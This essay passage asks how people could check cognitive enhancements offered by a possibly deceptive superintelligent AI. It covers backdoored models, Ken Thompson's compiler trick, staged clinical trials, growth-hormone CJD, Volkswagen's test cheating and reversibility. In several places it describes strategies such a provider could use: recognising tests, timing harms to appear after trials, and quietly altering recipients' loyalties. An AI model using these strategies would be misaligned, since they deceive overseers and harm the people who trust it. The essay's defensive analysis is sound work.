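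How much of this applies to biology depends on what the enhancement contains. Many experimental brain implants use machine-learning models to interpret signals from the brain, and a supplier could plant a backdoor in such a model as it could in a bank's. For gene treatments, no theorem shows that a designer could hide a flaw from every efficient inspection. In practice, though, biological enhancements are harder to inspect, because the bank's inspectors have an exact copy of the model and can run it a million times, whereas nobody has an exact description of a living brain or can rerun one from the same starting point. A provider that understood brains far better than its inspectors might hide a flaw without any cryptography. The remedies apply less well to biology than the problem does, because removing a flaw with the 2024 paper's method would require a mathematical rule for how a healthy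 brain should respond, and nobody has one.

Inspectors also depend on their instruments. A compiler is a program that turns code people can read into instructions a machine can run. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a corrupted compiler that added a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. It also added the instructions for doing all this to every new compiler it produced. Thompson could therefore delete the malicious lines from the readable code, and the trick would survive even though anyone who read that code would find nothing wrong. He concluded that people cannot trust code they did not entirely create themselves.

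DNA sequencers and brain scanners rely on software, and a provider that had helped to write it could make them miss the provider's own changes. Biologists can help guard against this by using old machines that have never been connected to a network, or by measuring the same thing with two unrelated physical methods. David A. Wheeler described a comparable defence for software, which exposes a corrupted compiler by checking it against an independent one. None of these precautions helps if the inspectors have taken an earlier enhancement from the same provider, because it may have altered their judgement.

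### Making the enhancement without the provider's help

People who cannot check a finished design could refuse finished designs altogether. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky discussed a science-fiction novel in which superintelligences will help anyone alter their own mind, so that a single rash moment can destroy a person. He proposed that people should have to study neuroscience until they could make such changes themselves. For the most dangerous powers, they would have to do the science as well as the engineering, and he thought an authority might be justified in banning standard textbooks in some fields to ensure this. He hoped that people who had become smart enough to do something so dangerous would also be smart enough to decide against it. He distinguished a power that people grow into from one they are given early, which he called a devil's offer.

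Yudkowsky was worried about people ruining themselves with well-meant help, but his rule that people should invent their own enhancements would also remove the risk of a deceptive designer. The remaining danger would be mostly honest error, which may grow because human engineers will make mistakes that a superintelligence would have avoided. His hope that doing the work would make people wiser is doubtful. Physicists did their own science before they built nuclear weapons, and the effort did not make the people who controlled the weapons noticeably wiser.

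The main drawback of relying on human science alone is time, because people might need many decades to design a large and safe increase in intelligence. The Human Genome Project needed about 13 years to read most of one human genome, and two decades later biologists still did not know what many of the genes do. In a simple example, the wait is 50 years, a sincere offer would bring the same benefit every year, and people are 95% confident that the offer is sincere. Waiting is then better only if a false offer would do more harm than 19 × 50 = 950 years of the benefit would do good. At 50% confidence, the figure is 50 years. The damage from permanent control over humanity could easily exceed either figure, while the damage from a treatment that harmed a few thousand volunteers would not. This calculation leaves out whatever else might happen during the wait. Jed McCaleb guessed that people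 would lose control to AI in about six years, and anyone who agrees with him would consider 50 years far too long.

One compromise is to let the provider teach but not design. A thirteenth-century builder could learn how an air conditioner works if someone led him through small experiments, starting with how a wet hand feels cold as it dries. He could repeat each experiment himself, so he would not have to trust his teacher. The provider could teach people neuroscience the same way, perhaps in years instead of decades. But the provider would choose the lessons, and it could leave something out even if everything it taught was true. The builder might learn exactly how his machine cools the air without learning that its gas damages the ozone layer.

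Yudkowsky argued that a benevolent superintelligence might never offer certain choices. He wrote that people are bad at judging the flaws in their own decisions and that more options don't always help them. For example, an acquaintance of his is afraid of flying, so he drives across the country even though flying is safer. Gravity also restricts people without their consent, and they don't consider it tyranny.

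Yudkowsky's reasoning starts from a superintelligence that is already benevolent, so people can't use it to find out whether theirs is. A misaligned provider might also withhold enhancements, to keep people weak. Yudkowsky warned against trusting every agent that claims to be trustworthy, especially one weak enough to need people's goodwill, and a provider with a reason to make a false offer is such an agent. If he is right about benevolent systems, an offer to teach is a slightly better sign than an offer of a finished implant, but only until a deceiver learns that people see it that way.

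### How well inspection works against each kind of provider

Inspection works best when the provider is honest but mistaken. An honest provider wants people to find its errors, so it will simplify the design, answer questions and point out the parts it is least sure of. People may also notice things it has misunderstood, above all about what they want from their own lives. They will still miss slow biological harms that nobody has predicted, and can only find those by testing the enhancement in use.

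If a deceiver has about human ability, inspecting its design is about as useful as an audit. Experts who reject everything they cannot follow will catch some frauds and make others too difficult to attempt. Even if a quarter of fraudulent designs passed, passing would still be useful evidence that a design was honest. The one exception is an enhancement that depends on a trained model from a supplier people do not trust, which they should not accept however carefully they have inspected it. Humans have already proved that such models can contain undetectable backdoors, so a human-level deceiver could use the same methods.

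A deceiver far smarter than its checkers can choose a kind of harm they cannot specify. Suppose a false offer is equally likely to involve hidden damage, altered loyalties or dependence on the provider. If formal proofs and dismantling devices expose 95% of the designs that create dependence but none of the others, about 68% of false offers pass. If 95% of sincere offers also pass, passing raises the probability that an offer is sincere only from 50% to 58%. Even that gain disappears once the provider knows what the checkers can prove, because it will alter loyalties instead of creating dependence. The checks would still give recipients some protection, because a provider that must submit an implant with no receiver and no need for upkeep has fewer ways to exploit them later, whatever it intended. But the checkers still cannot tell whether the implant will change what recipients want.

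## What can a staged trial reveal?

Even if nobody understands an implant's design well enough to predict what it will do to its users, people can learn about its effects by giving it to a few volunteers and watching them. Doctors had given patients aspirin for about seventy years, and knew a good deal about its effects, before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain.

Medicine tests drugs in stages so that a bad one harms few people. According to *Step 3*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), phase 1 tests a new drug on 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, for several months to find out how much the body can tolerate. Phase 2 tests it on up to several hundred patients for up to two years, and phase 3 on 300 to 3,000 for one to four years. Phase 4 follows several thousand more after the FDA approves the drug. The FDA's figures for how many drugs move on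 from each phase imply that only six or seven in a hundred get through the first three. *Phases of an investigation*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, allows the phases to overlap, which saves time but means a larger trial may start before a smaller one has finished.

Each larger stage can reveal rarer harms than the one before. A harm that affects one person in ten will almost certainly appear among 50 volunteers. A harm that affects one in a hundred has only about a 40% chance of appearing among 50 volunteers, but a 99% chance among 500.

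Researchers also write stopping rules before a trial begins, so that they don't have to argue later about how much harm is too much. For example, a rule might end the trial if two of the first 50 volunteers have a seizure. The FDA can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops a trial, if volunteers face an unreasonable risk or have received misleading information.

### The rule of three

Suppose 1,000 volunteers take the enhancement and none comes to harm. If each person's chance of harm is p, the chance that all n volunteers escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean result satisfies

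(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. If none of n people is harmed, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n. For 1,000 people, the bound is about 0.3%.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons and credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. Several surgical teams had reported series of keyhole operations in which no patient lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Eypasch calculated the upper bound on this risk as 0.4% for the largest series and 12% for the smallest.

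A bound of 0.3% is less reassuring for a treatment that everyone may take. If 500 million people accept the enhancement, as many as 1.5 million could be harmed within that bound. Lowering it to one in a million would take a trial of three million volunteers with no one harmed. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 50 of the 1,000 volunteers carry a certain gene variant, the trial can show only that the risk for carriers is at most 6%.

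Regulators accept looser bounds than these. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline agreed with Japan and the United States, covers drugs for the long-term treatment of conditions that don't threaten life. Under the guideline, about 1,500 people should take such a drug before approval, 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for a year. If none of those 100 people suffers serious harm during the year, that bounds the one-year rate of serious harm at 3%.

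The rule holds only if the volunteers' results are independent and later use resembles the trial. If 1,000 people all received doses from one unusually clean batch, their results count for much less than 1,000 independent ones. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, note that trial participants often differ from the patients who later receive a treatment, partly because many trials exclude those most likely to come to harm. They add that trial reports are unlikely to contain information on long-term harms. Researchers also find more harms when they use a checklist than when they wait for complaints, but a checklist for an enhancement may not include loyalty to its provider.

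### Growth hormone and a disease that took decades to appear

Later use can differ from a trial even if no one lied. From 1963 to 1985, a US government programme supplied doctors with growth hormone from the pituitary glands of dead people, and they gave it to nearly 7,700 children who were not growing properly. In 1985 the government learned that three young men who had received it had died of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (CJD), a rare and fatal brain disease, and it immediately stopped distribution. *National Hormone & Pituitary Program (NHPP)*, a fact sheet from the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases, now reports 36 cases of CJD among the recipients, who fell ill 14 to 51 years after their treatment began.

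Outcomes were worse in France, where the fact sheet lists 123 cases among 1,700 recipients, and in the United Kingdom, where it lists 81 among 1,849. Worldwide, about 30,000 children received this kind of hormone, according to *An overview of human prion diseases*. Manufacturers extracted it from 5,000 to 20,000 glands at a time, so a few infected glands could contaminate a whole batch. *Cadaveric Human Growth Hormone–Associated Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease with Long Latency Period, United States* (Ribeiro, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at 254 cases by January 2024.

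About 1.4% of the Americans who started treatment before 1977 developed CJD. The shortest delay that Ribeiro and colleagues report for any American case is 10 years. If researchers had given the early hormone to 1,000 children in 1963 and followed them for nine years, they would have seen no CJD, and the rule of three would have put the risk at no more than 0.3%. That bound would have been correct for those nine years but only about a fifth of the children's lifetime risk.

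The European Medicines Agency's guideline wouldn't have called for even nine years. It assumes that most adverse effects first appear within a few months and calls for longer trials when animal studies, similar drugs or the drug's behaviour in the body suggest late harm. Animal studies would have given little warning in this case. Government researchers later injected samples of every available preparation of the hormone into monkeys' brains, where CJD develops faster, and watched the monkeys for 10 years. One fell ill after five and a half years, but two others given the same preparation from different vials did not. For an enhancement unlike any existing drug, there would also be no similar drugs to suggest late harm.

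Officials noticed the danger partly because CJD is rare in young people. A treatment that caused a common disease of old age would be much harder to catch. British researchers have claimed that the hormone also transmitted Alzheimer's disease to eight recipients. NIDDK's *Interagency Coordinating Committee on Human Growth Hormone and Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease* (2026) records that several American experts doubt this. It also records that, of about 1,485 American recipients who have died, four had death certificates mentioning Alzheimer's, which is in line with the general population. After 41 years of follow-up, researchers still disagree about whether the hormone caused a second disease.

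Delayed harm has also followed brain implants. From 2007, surgeons in Oxford implanted electrodes in patients with severe chronic pain, to stimulate a part of the brain that makes pain distressing. *Unexpected Complications of Novel Deep Brain Stimulation Treatments* (Maslen, Cheeran and colleagues, 2017) reports that 14 of 16 patients from late 2011 onwards felt an appreciable benefit during a week of trial stimulation and went on to a full implant. In 2014 the team halted the programme, and a review identified six patients with apparent seizures. Neurologists assessed four of them, whose recurring attacks had begun 12 to 24 months after surgery. Two had developed epilepsy, and both later asked to have the stimulation switched back on. Their requests are a reason to end trials according to a rule written in advance, since volunteers may want to continue even when the treatment is harming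 them.

### Effects designed to appear after the trial

A deceptive provider, unlike an honest manufacturer, can choose how long a harm takes to appear. If it knows that volunteers will take the gene treatment for two years before general release, it can design the dementia to begin in year three or year fifteen. In his list for MIRI, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that spreads microscopic machines through the air into people's bloodstreams, where they stay hidden until a timer sets them off. An implant could delay its harm with an ordinary clock.

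A staged trial can also miss effects that matter only at a certain scale. Suppose an implant makes people three percentage points more likely to vote the way the provider prefers. A trial that compared 500 volunteers with 500 untreated people would probably miss this, because chance alone often produces a gap of that size. It would need about 4,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Yet if all 100 million voters in a country had the implant, it would shift three million votes. A gene treatment might also weaken resistance to some virus. Volunteers scattered through a city would rarely catch it because their untreated neighbours would seldom pass it on, but an outbreak could spread quickly once most of the city had taken the treatment.

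People have already built products to cheat tests. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests from signs such as an unmoving steering wheel, and fully ran the pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. The company sold such cars for about six years before it admitted the fraud in 2015.

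AI models sometimes recognise tests and misbehave less when they do, as Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). That finding is about AI behaviour and doesn't show that a finished implant could tell a trial from ordinary use. To make that possible, a designer would have to build a detector into the implant, as Volkswagen's engineers did with their cars.

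### Fixed and updatable enhancements

An enhancement is fixed if the provider can't change it once the recipient has it. Examples include a one-time gene treatment and an implant with no receiver and software that nobody can rewrite. A fixed enhancement can still contain a timer, but the designer must decide in advance when the harm will happen, and whatever causes it is already in the volunteers' bodies during the trial. If the trial lasts long enough under the right conditions, the harm will appear.

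The provider of an updatable enhancement can send new software, supply refills or make adjustments. Suppose 1,000 volunteers use an implant of this kind for ten years, and all become sharper and stay healthy. In year eleven the authorities approve it for everyone, and in year twelve the provider sends an update that makes users trust the provider more. The trial could not have found this effect, because the software that caused it did not yet exist.

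The clean trial shows mainly that the provider chose not to harm the volunteers while everyone was watching. A sincere provider would make that choice, and so would a misaligned one that wanted access to everyone else. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and ten years of perfect results barely change how likely it is that the offer is sincere. Passing takes no special skill at concealment, so even a deceiver of about human ability could do it. The trial can still show that the surgery is safe and that the electrodes don't damage the brain.

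The finding about AI models matters more here because the provider's behaviour determines what an updatable implant does. A provider that recognises the trial can behave well until it ends. Yudkowsky also argues, in his list for MIRI, that some problems may not appear until an AI could actually defeat the people in charge of it. In a trial with 1,000 users, a provider has little to gain from betraying them.

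Refills raise the same problem even without software. The American growth-hormone patients who developed CJD received the hormone for eight years on average, from many different preparations. In 1977 the programme moved production to a laboratory with a new purification step, and nobody who began treatment with the programme's hormone after that has developed CJD. That change made the product much safer, but a provider that makes every monthly dose could just as easily change its product for the worse.

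### Hidden tests, random timing, long waits and a ban on updates

People could try to hide which cases are tests. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose Volkswagen by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads, where the software didn't detect a test. Similarly, the authorities could tell the provider that general release had begun when only 1,000 people had received the enhancement. The authorities would have to fake factory orders, hospital records and news reports well enough to fool something much smarter than they are. Even if they succeeded, a timer set for year fifteen would still go off then, because it doesn't depend on recognising a test. A provider could also defeat the trick by waiting until it could confirm that 100 million people had the implant.

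A trial of random length makes timers riskier for the provider. Suppose officials draw lots at the end of each year, with a 1 in 10 chance that the trial ends. A harm set for the end of year six would always escape a five-year trial, but it has a 53% chance of appearing during this one. To get that chance below 5%, the provider would have to delay the harm for 29 years. A provider that needs people's cooperation soon may find that too long, so the lottery burdens false offers but not sincere ones, as Spence's argument requires. But the trial might also end after one year, so people would need to set a minimum length.

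Random timing can also help with updatable enhancements if inspectors examine some users' implants without warning, as sports authorities test athletes for drugs. The provider would then risk discovery whenever it sent a harmful update. But inspectors would have to recognise the harm in the new software, and a provider in constant contact with an implant might notice that someone was examining it.

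A staged trial may have to run for decades to reveal some harms. *Iatrogenic Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease from Commercial Cadaveric Human Growth Hormone* (Appleby, Lu and colleagues, 2013) gives a mean delay of 17 years between exposure and illness for the growth-hormone cases known at the time, so a 17-year trial would have missed many of them. A pause in new cases isn't a safe signal to stop either. *Prospective 25-year surveillance of prion diseases in France, 1992 to 2016* describes patients with one genetic type who had all fallen ill within 16 years of exposure. No new case of that type appeared for well over a decade after 2000, but in 2015 another patient fell ill, 31 years after exposure.

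Long follow-up also depends on good records. The American government never obtained the names of about 1,400 growth-hormone recipients, and five of the 36 known cases came from that group. Even regular brain scans might not have given early warning. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a woman who started treatment at seven and fell ill at 58. After her symptoms began, her first scan looked normal, and her doctor initially suspected a different disorder.

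Waiting works better if volunteers start many years before everyone else. If a gene treatment causes dementia fifteen years after a person takes it, and the volunteers began twenty years ahead, they will fall ill before anyone else has taken it. But this lead gives no warning if an implant's clock triggers the harm on a set date, since everyone would suffer it on the same day. Engineers can look for such a trigger by setting the clocks of spare implants forward to 2060, as programmers did when they checked software for the year 2000, but they have no such shortcut for a living brain.

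A ban on updates would do the most to restore the trial's value, because later recipients would get the product the volunteers tested. The ban would have to cover refills and adjustments as well as software. Human-run factories could make the treatment from a fixed recipe and keep samples of each batch for comparison. Inspectors could check that an implant has no receiver.

The ban on updates does harm when the provider is honest, because nobody can correct a mistake it finds later. One compromise would treat each update as a new product with its own trial, and require a human authority to approve it before any implant could install it. This safeguard could fail in an emergency. If ten million implants began to fail and the provider had a repair ready, the authority would face enormous pressure to skip the trial, and a deceptive provider could have designed the failure to create that pressure.

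### What a clean trial is worth

Trials are good at finding severe harms that appear quickly in many people. They can also establish that an enhancement raises ability. Examiners can write new problems after the treatment, test volunteers in a room that blocks radio signals so that nothing outside can send them answers, and compare their scores with their scores from before it. Even a provider far smarter than the examiners would find it hard to fake a large, lasting improvement. But a deceptive provider can offer real benefits too, so the improvement is little evidence that the provider is sincere.

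A staged trial is probably the best single check people have against honest error. An honest provider has no reason to time a harm to appear after the trial, and it will help researchers decide what to measure and for how long. The main harm a trial could still miss is slow harm, like that caused by growth hormone. Losing the ability to update the enhancement also matters most when the provider is honest, because a well-meaning provider would use updates to repair what the trial had missed.

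A deceptive AI with roughly human-level ability faces some of the same difficulties as the people testing its product. If it wants a gene treatment to cause dementia in year fifteen, it can't be sure the timing will work unless it has tried the treatment on people for fifteen years. Some of its designs will cause harm too early and be caught in the trial. If half are caught this way, and 95% of sincere offers pass, a clean trial raises confidence that an offer of a fixed biological enhancement is sincere from 50% to 66%. A timer is much easier to build in software, so a clean trial is weaker evidence of sincerity for an implant, and almost no evidence if the implant can be updated.

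A provider far smarter than its checkers may predict the treatment's effects without trying it on anyone. It can read or guess the trial's rules and choose a harm they won't catch. Insincere offers then pass about as often as sincere ones, even if the enhancement itself doesn't change, so a clean result should barely change confidence in the provider's sincerity. A long trial may still force such a provider to postpone what it wants, which has some value if it needs human cooperation in the meantime.

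The trial's protective value is more reliable. While it lasts, the trial confines the harm to the volunteers at all three levels, as long as the change can't spread between people and the volunteers hold no important positions. A provider that altered the loyalties of 500 volunteers would gain far more if some of them sat on the committee that decides when the trial ends.

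## Can an enhancement be undone?

If a trial goes badly, or a harm it missed comes to light later, the people who took the enhancement will want to go back to how they were. Doctors already have some experience of reversal from deep brain stimulation, a treatment used mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. A surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain, and a battery-powered device in the chest sends a current through them. Doctors often call the treatment reversible because they can switch the current off, whereas surgery that treats the same disorders by destroying a little brain tissue is permanent.

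Critics reply that some effects of stimulation are permanent. In *No going back?*, the ethicist Jonathan Pugh (2019) defended a limited version of the doctors' claim by separating two meanings of "reversible". In the weaker sense, a change is reversible if it isn't permanent. In the stronger sense, which Pugh calls full-blooded, people can also control whether and when it ends. In his blog post *Reversibility, Colds, and Neurosurgery*, he imagines a friend assuring someone in bed with a cold that its effects are entirely reversible. The friend is right in the weaker sense, because the cold will pass, but neither of them can control when it does.

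A promise to undo an enhancement could mean stopping the intervention, ending its effects, or restoring the person's earlier state. The evidence Pugh cites shows that the first can happen without the other two. Switching off a stimulator stops the intervention at once, and much of its effect ends soon afterwards. But post-mortem studies have found a small amount of damage and scarring from inserting the electrodes, and perhaps from long stimulation too. Diana Ruge and colleagues examined patients with movement disorders who had received stimulation for more than four and a half years, and found benefits that persisted without the current. They suggested that the patients' brains might have reorganised. An earlier study, which switched off the stimulation after only six months, had found no such lasting benefit. Pugh also mentions the two Oxford pain patients who developed epilepsy, and early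 evidence of lasting psychiatric effects in people treated for depression. He accepts that nobody has enough long-term data to know what else persists.

Pugh concludes that stimulation is partly reversible and that people should ask which effects remain. A scar from a minor operation is permanent, but it is much less serious than an amputation. Some permanent effects are welcome, since a lasting cure is better than one that needs a battery. If people don't yet trust the provider of an enhancement, the most serious effect that could remain is a change in how the recipient judges that provider.

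### Drugs, implants, genes and memories

How much people can undo depends on the kind of enhancement:

| Change | Stop the intervention | End its effects | Restore the earlier state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Yes, by taking no more | Mostly, within hours or weeks | Not fully, if the brain has adapted to the drug |
| Brain implant | Yes, by cutting the current | Many of them, usually within hours | No, because scars and perhaps new connections remain |
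| Gene edit | Nothing is left to stop | Only with a second edit or a built-in switch | Unlikely once the brain has developed differently |
| Knowledge or values gained while enhanced | Nothing is left to stop | Only by forgetting or a change of mind | No |

Meier and D’Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, note that psychoactive drugs have half-lives (the time the body takes to clear half a dose) ranging from a few hours to several weeks. Stopping a drug suddenly can also cause withdrawal symptoms.

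Treated cells keep a gene edit after the treatment ends. A second edit could restore the original DNA in the cells it reached, but it would not undo connections the brain had formed in the meantime. A designer could instead build in a switch. Since the 1990s, biologists have given mice genes that are active only while the animals receive doxycycline, a common antibiotic. With a similar switch, a person could end the direct effects of an enhancement by stopping the drug. Many factories make doxycycline, so the provider would not control the supply.

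Changes to knowledge and values are the hardest to reverse. Suppose a woman with an implant learns quantum physics, loses her religious faith and comes to admire the provider. These changes would remain after she switched the implant off, and undoing them would take another alteration of her brain, probably designed by the same provider. If she reached her new views by thinking well, she has no reason to want them removed. But the same persistence would help a dishonest provider. Suppose engineers had implants that made the provider's proposals feel convincing. Switching the implants off would end that feeling, but after ten years an engineer would also have opinions, friendships and a public record of supporting the provider, and would see no reason to give them up.

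Pugh's stronger sense of reversibility also doesn't specify who controls the reversal. If a treatment wears off without a monthly adjustment that only the provider can make, its effects are temporary and someone can control when they end, but that person is the provider. The power to reverse an enhancement protects recipients if they hold it themselves, but a provider who holds it could use it against them.

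### A patient with two states of mind

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch patient with advanced Parkinson's disease whose stimulator made him manic three years after it was implanted. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and lost the mental competence to make decisions. A mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the current, his mood became normal and his insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became much worse, so he had to choose between the two conditions.

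In Pugh's account, the man could live in a nursing home without stimulation, competent but severely disabled, or on a psychiatric ward with it, manic but able to move acceptably well. He decided while the stimulation was off and he was competent, and he chose to have it back. He knew both conditions from experience, which no patient can before the operation. But he was also choosing a state in which he would no longer be competent to reconsider.

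Pugh relates the case to an argument by the philosopher L. A. Paul. Paul calls an experience transformative if it is radically new to a person and fundamentally changes them. Nobody can know beforehand what such an experience will be like, and it may change the values by which they would judge it. In her best-known example, someone's friends have all become vampires and recommend it. They love their new lives, but they are judging them by the tastes of vampires, so it is unclear how anyone could make an informed choice to join them. The same difficulty applies to an enhancement whose recipients all recommend it.

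Pugh answers that reversible treatment lets people discover what the new state is like without committing themselves to it. This works less well when the treatment raises intelligence. Once the Dutch patient regained his insight, he could understand what had happened to him while he was manic. But a woman who spent an enhanced year on physics might remember, after the enhancement was reversed, that the work was wonderful and yet be unable to follow her own notes, so she could not tell whether her thinking had been any good.

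### Asking the same person twice

Meier and D'Sa think doctors should routinely use the off switch. If a patient with a stimulator seems unable to make a medical decision, they propose switching the device on or off to see whether the ability returns. If the patient can decide, they propose offering to ask the same question with the device on and with it off. Ruth, a fictional patient in their paper, has a stimulator that lowers her mood, and she must choose between two operations for bowel cancer. With the stimulator on, she prefers the simpler one, which leaves the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face a harder operation that might remove the cancer. She is legally competent both times, so a competence test would not reveal that her preference changes.

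When the two answers differ, Meier and D'Sa see five ways to proceed:

- Follow the answer from the state the patient is usually in.
- Follow the latest answer.
- Follow the earliest answer.
- Show the patient the reasons they gave in the other state, and ask again.
- Change the treatments on offer until the patient gives the same answer in both states.

They do not rank these, because a ranking would depend on what makes a wish authentically someone's own, and philosophers disagree about that. They expect that showing patients their earlier reasons would give doctors the most detailed picture. But the patient is always either receiving the current or not, so there is no neutral state in which to weigh the two sets of reasons. Patients also often cannot tell the effects of the current from their own thinking. Because they remember how they were with the device on, switching it off never returns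 them completely to their earlier condition.

A dishonest provider could exploit several of these rules. If the recipient's usual state decides, then after ten years of enhancement that state is the enhanced one. If the latest answer counts, the provider would want the question asked while the enhancement is active.

### When the enhanced state reasons better

The Dutch patient was competent in only one of his states, so his doctors knew when to ask him what he wanted. An enhanced person would be competent in both states but would reason better in the enhanced one. Suppose a woman wants to keep her implant whenever it is on and to be rid of it whenever it is off. There is a good case for following her enhanced judgement, because she remembers life without the implant and can better predict what will follow from each choice. People already trust decisions they make when rested over those they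 make when exhausted, and to her enhanced self, the baseline state (life without the enhancement's direct effects) may seem like permanent exhaustion.

That case assumes the implant improved her reasoning without changing her values. If it also changed her loyalties, she would argue more ably for the provider, so her wish to keep it is poor evidence that the implant is good. If 90% of people with a good implant would want to keep it while it was on, and 99% of people with a loyalty-altering one would, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91, which means her wish to keep it very slightly lowers the odds that the implant is good.

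The subject of the disagreement may be more informative. If the woman thinks a bridge will fail and can show her calculations, an unenhanced engineer can check them, and nobody needs to decide which of her states to trust. When a disagreement depends on judgements that nobody else can check, people could look at whether her views changed on all subjects or mainly on the provider. Suppose she answers 100 questions in each state, ten of them about how much power the provider should have. If she changes her answers to eight of those ten but only nine of the other 90, she has reason to suspect tampering. But a good implant might have the same effect if it helped her understand something new about the provider, and a clever provider could change unrelated opinions to hide its tampering.

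When people can't settle the disagreement, the baseline answer should usually determine whether she continues. She can correct a mistaken return to baseline by taking up the enhancement again, provided it is still on offer, but if she stays enhanced by mistake, she may lose the chance to go back because some effects become permanent with time. This argument is weaker for someone who is dying or whose work is keeping other people alive, since she may not have time to correct a mistaken return.

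### Unaided skill after working with AI

Even if the enhancement itself leaves no trace, a person may have weaker skills after it is removed, through lack of practice. The nearest evidence comes from doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked possible growths on a screen, so it was a tool and not an enhancement. Once introduced, it was on some days and off others, following a random schedule.

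The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 that the doctors did without it in the three months afterwards. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the AI was introduced, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of those they examined without AI afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When they used the AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was also below the original rate, though the difference could be due to chance.

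The before-and-after comparison was not randomised, so something other than AI may explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men, but Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for age and sex. The total number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, largely because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the heavier workload might be responsible. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

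The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, so that study cannot show what happens after people give it up. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 Norwegian doctors, who did 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from before to after in either group. They suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. However, the less experienced doctors had more than a year of extra practice by the final phase, which could have hidden a loss, and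 some of them did few examinations in that phase.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed the wider research on doctors and AI and concluded that it does not establish how large or lasting such losses are. The Polish result is a reason to measure unaided skill, but on present evidence experienced doctors seem able to give up this sort of help without lasting damage.

A person who received an enhancement young would face a different problem. If a girl takes it at fifteen and stops at forty, she has no unenhanced adult life to return to. She may never have learned to plan a project or read a contract at her natural speed. Restoring her earlier state would make no sense, since that was the mind of a fifteen-year-old. Doctors could at most aim for the state she would have reached without the enhancement, which nobody could measure.

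### Return unless the person renews

Enhancements could revert by default. For example, an implant might switch itself off after eleven months, and its user would spend a month at baseline before deciding whether to renew. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay on devil's offers suggested a similar rule for people who modify their own minds, based on Windows XP. After a change to the screen settings, Windows soon restored the old ones unless the user confirmed the change, in case the new settings had made the screen unreadable. Another reader replied that the feature exists because the computer cannot predict whether the new settings will work. The same reason applies to a new brain design.

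Windows asks users to confirm new display settings while those settings are active. This works because a user who can read the question knows that the screen works. But someone whose implant had altered their loyalties would also confirm the change, so an enhancement should end before the person decides whether to renew it. Return by default can then protect people who no longer want to go back, whom a right to demand reversal would not help.

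The enhanced person would still have eleven months to prepare. She might disable the timer, or sign a five-year contract for work she can do only with the implant. She might also write a letter to her baseline self, arguing for renewal better than her baseline self can argue against it. Showing her the reasons she gave while enhanced, as Meier and D'Sa suggest for patients, would have the same effect as the letter.

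People may also renew because they have come to depend on the treatment. If stopping leaves them with worse memories than they had before they started, nearly everyone will renew. Before accepting a renewal as free consent, doctors should measure the person's abilities off the treatment and compare them with measurements from before the first treatment. If the person's memory has become worse, they need help to recover before anyone asks them whether to renew.

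If most of a population accepted enhancement, hospitals and power stations could not let all their staff return to baseline in the same month, so people would take turns. With turns spread evenly over the year, only one recipient in twelve would be at baseline at any time, and a provider that had altered recipients' loyalties would keep its influence over the rest. A country could return everyone to baseline before a vote on the provider's powers, but it would then have to do without its enhanced doctors and engineers for that month.

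The law would also have to change. Meier and D'Sa write that doctors may advise a competent patient to change a stimulator's settings but may not insist. They add that in England and Wales an earlier decision cannot bind a patient who is still competent. An enhanced woman could therefore cancel the return she had agreed to a year before. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to let people bind their future selves, which many would consider a serious loss of freedom. Binding her is easier to justify if she agrees to it before the first treatment and each enhanced period is short.

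### Testing the off switch

The provider would normally design the off switch along with the rest of the enhancement. A dishonest provider could make a switch that removes the extra ability but leaves the altered loyalties in place. The user would notice that she was thinking more slowly and assume that the whole enhancement was off.

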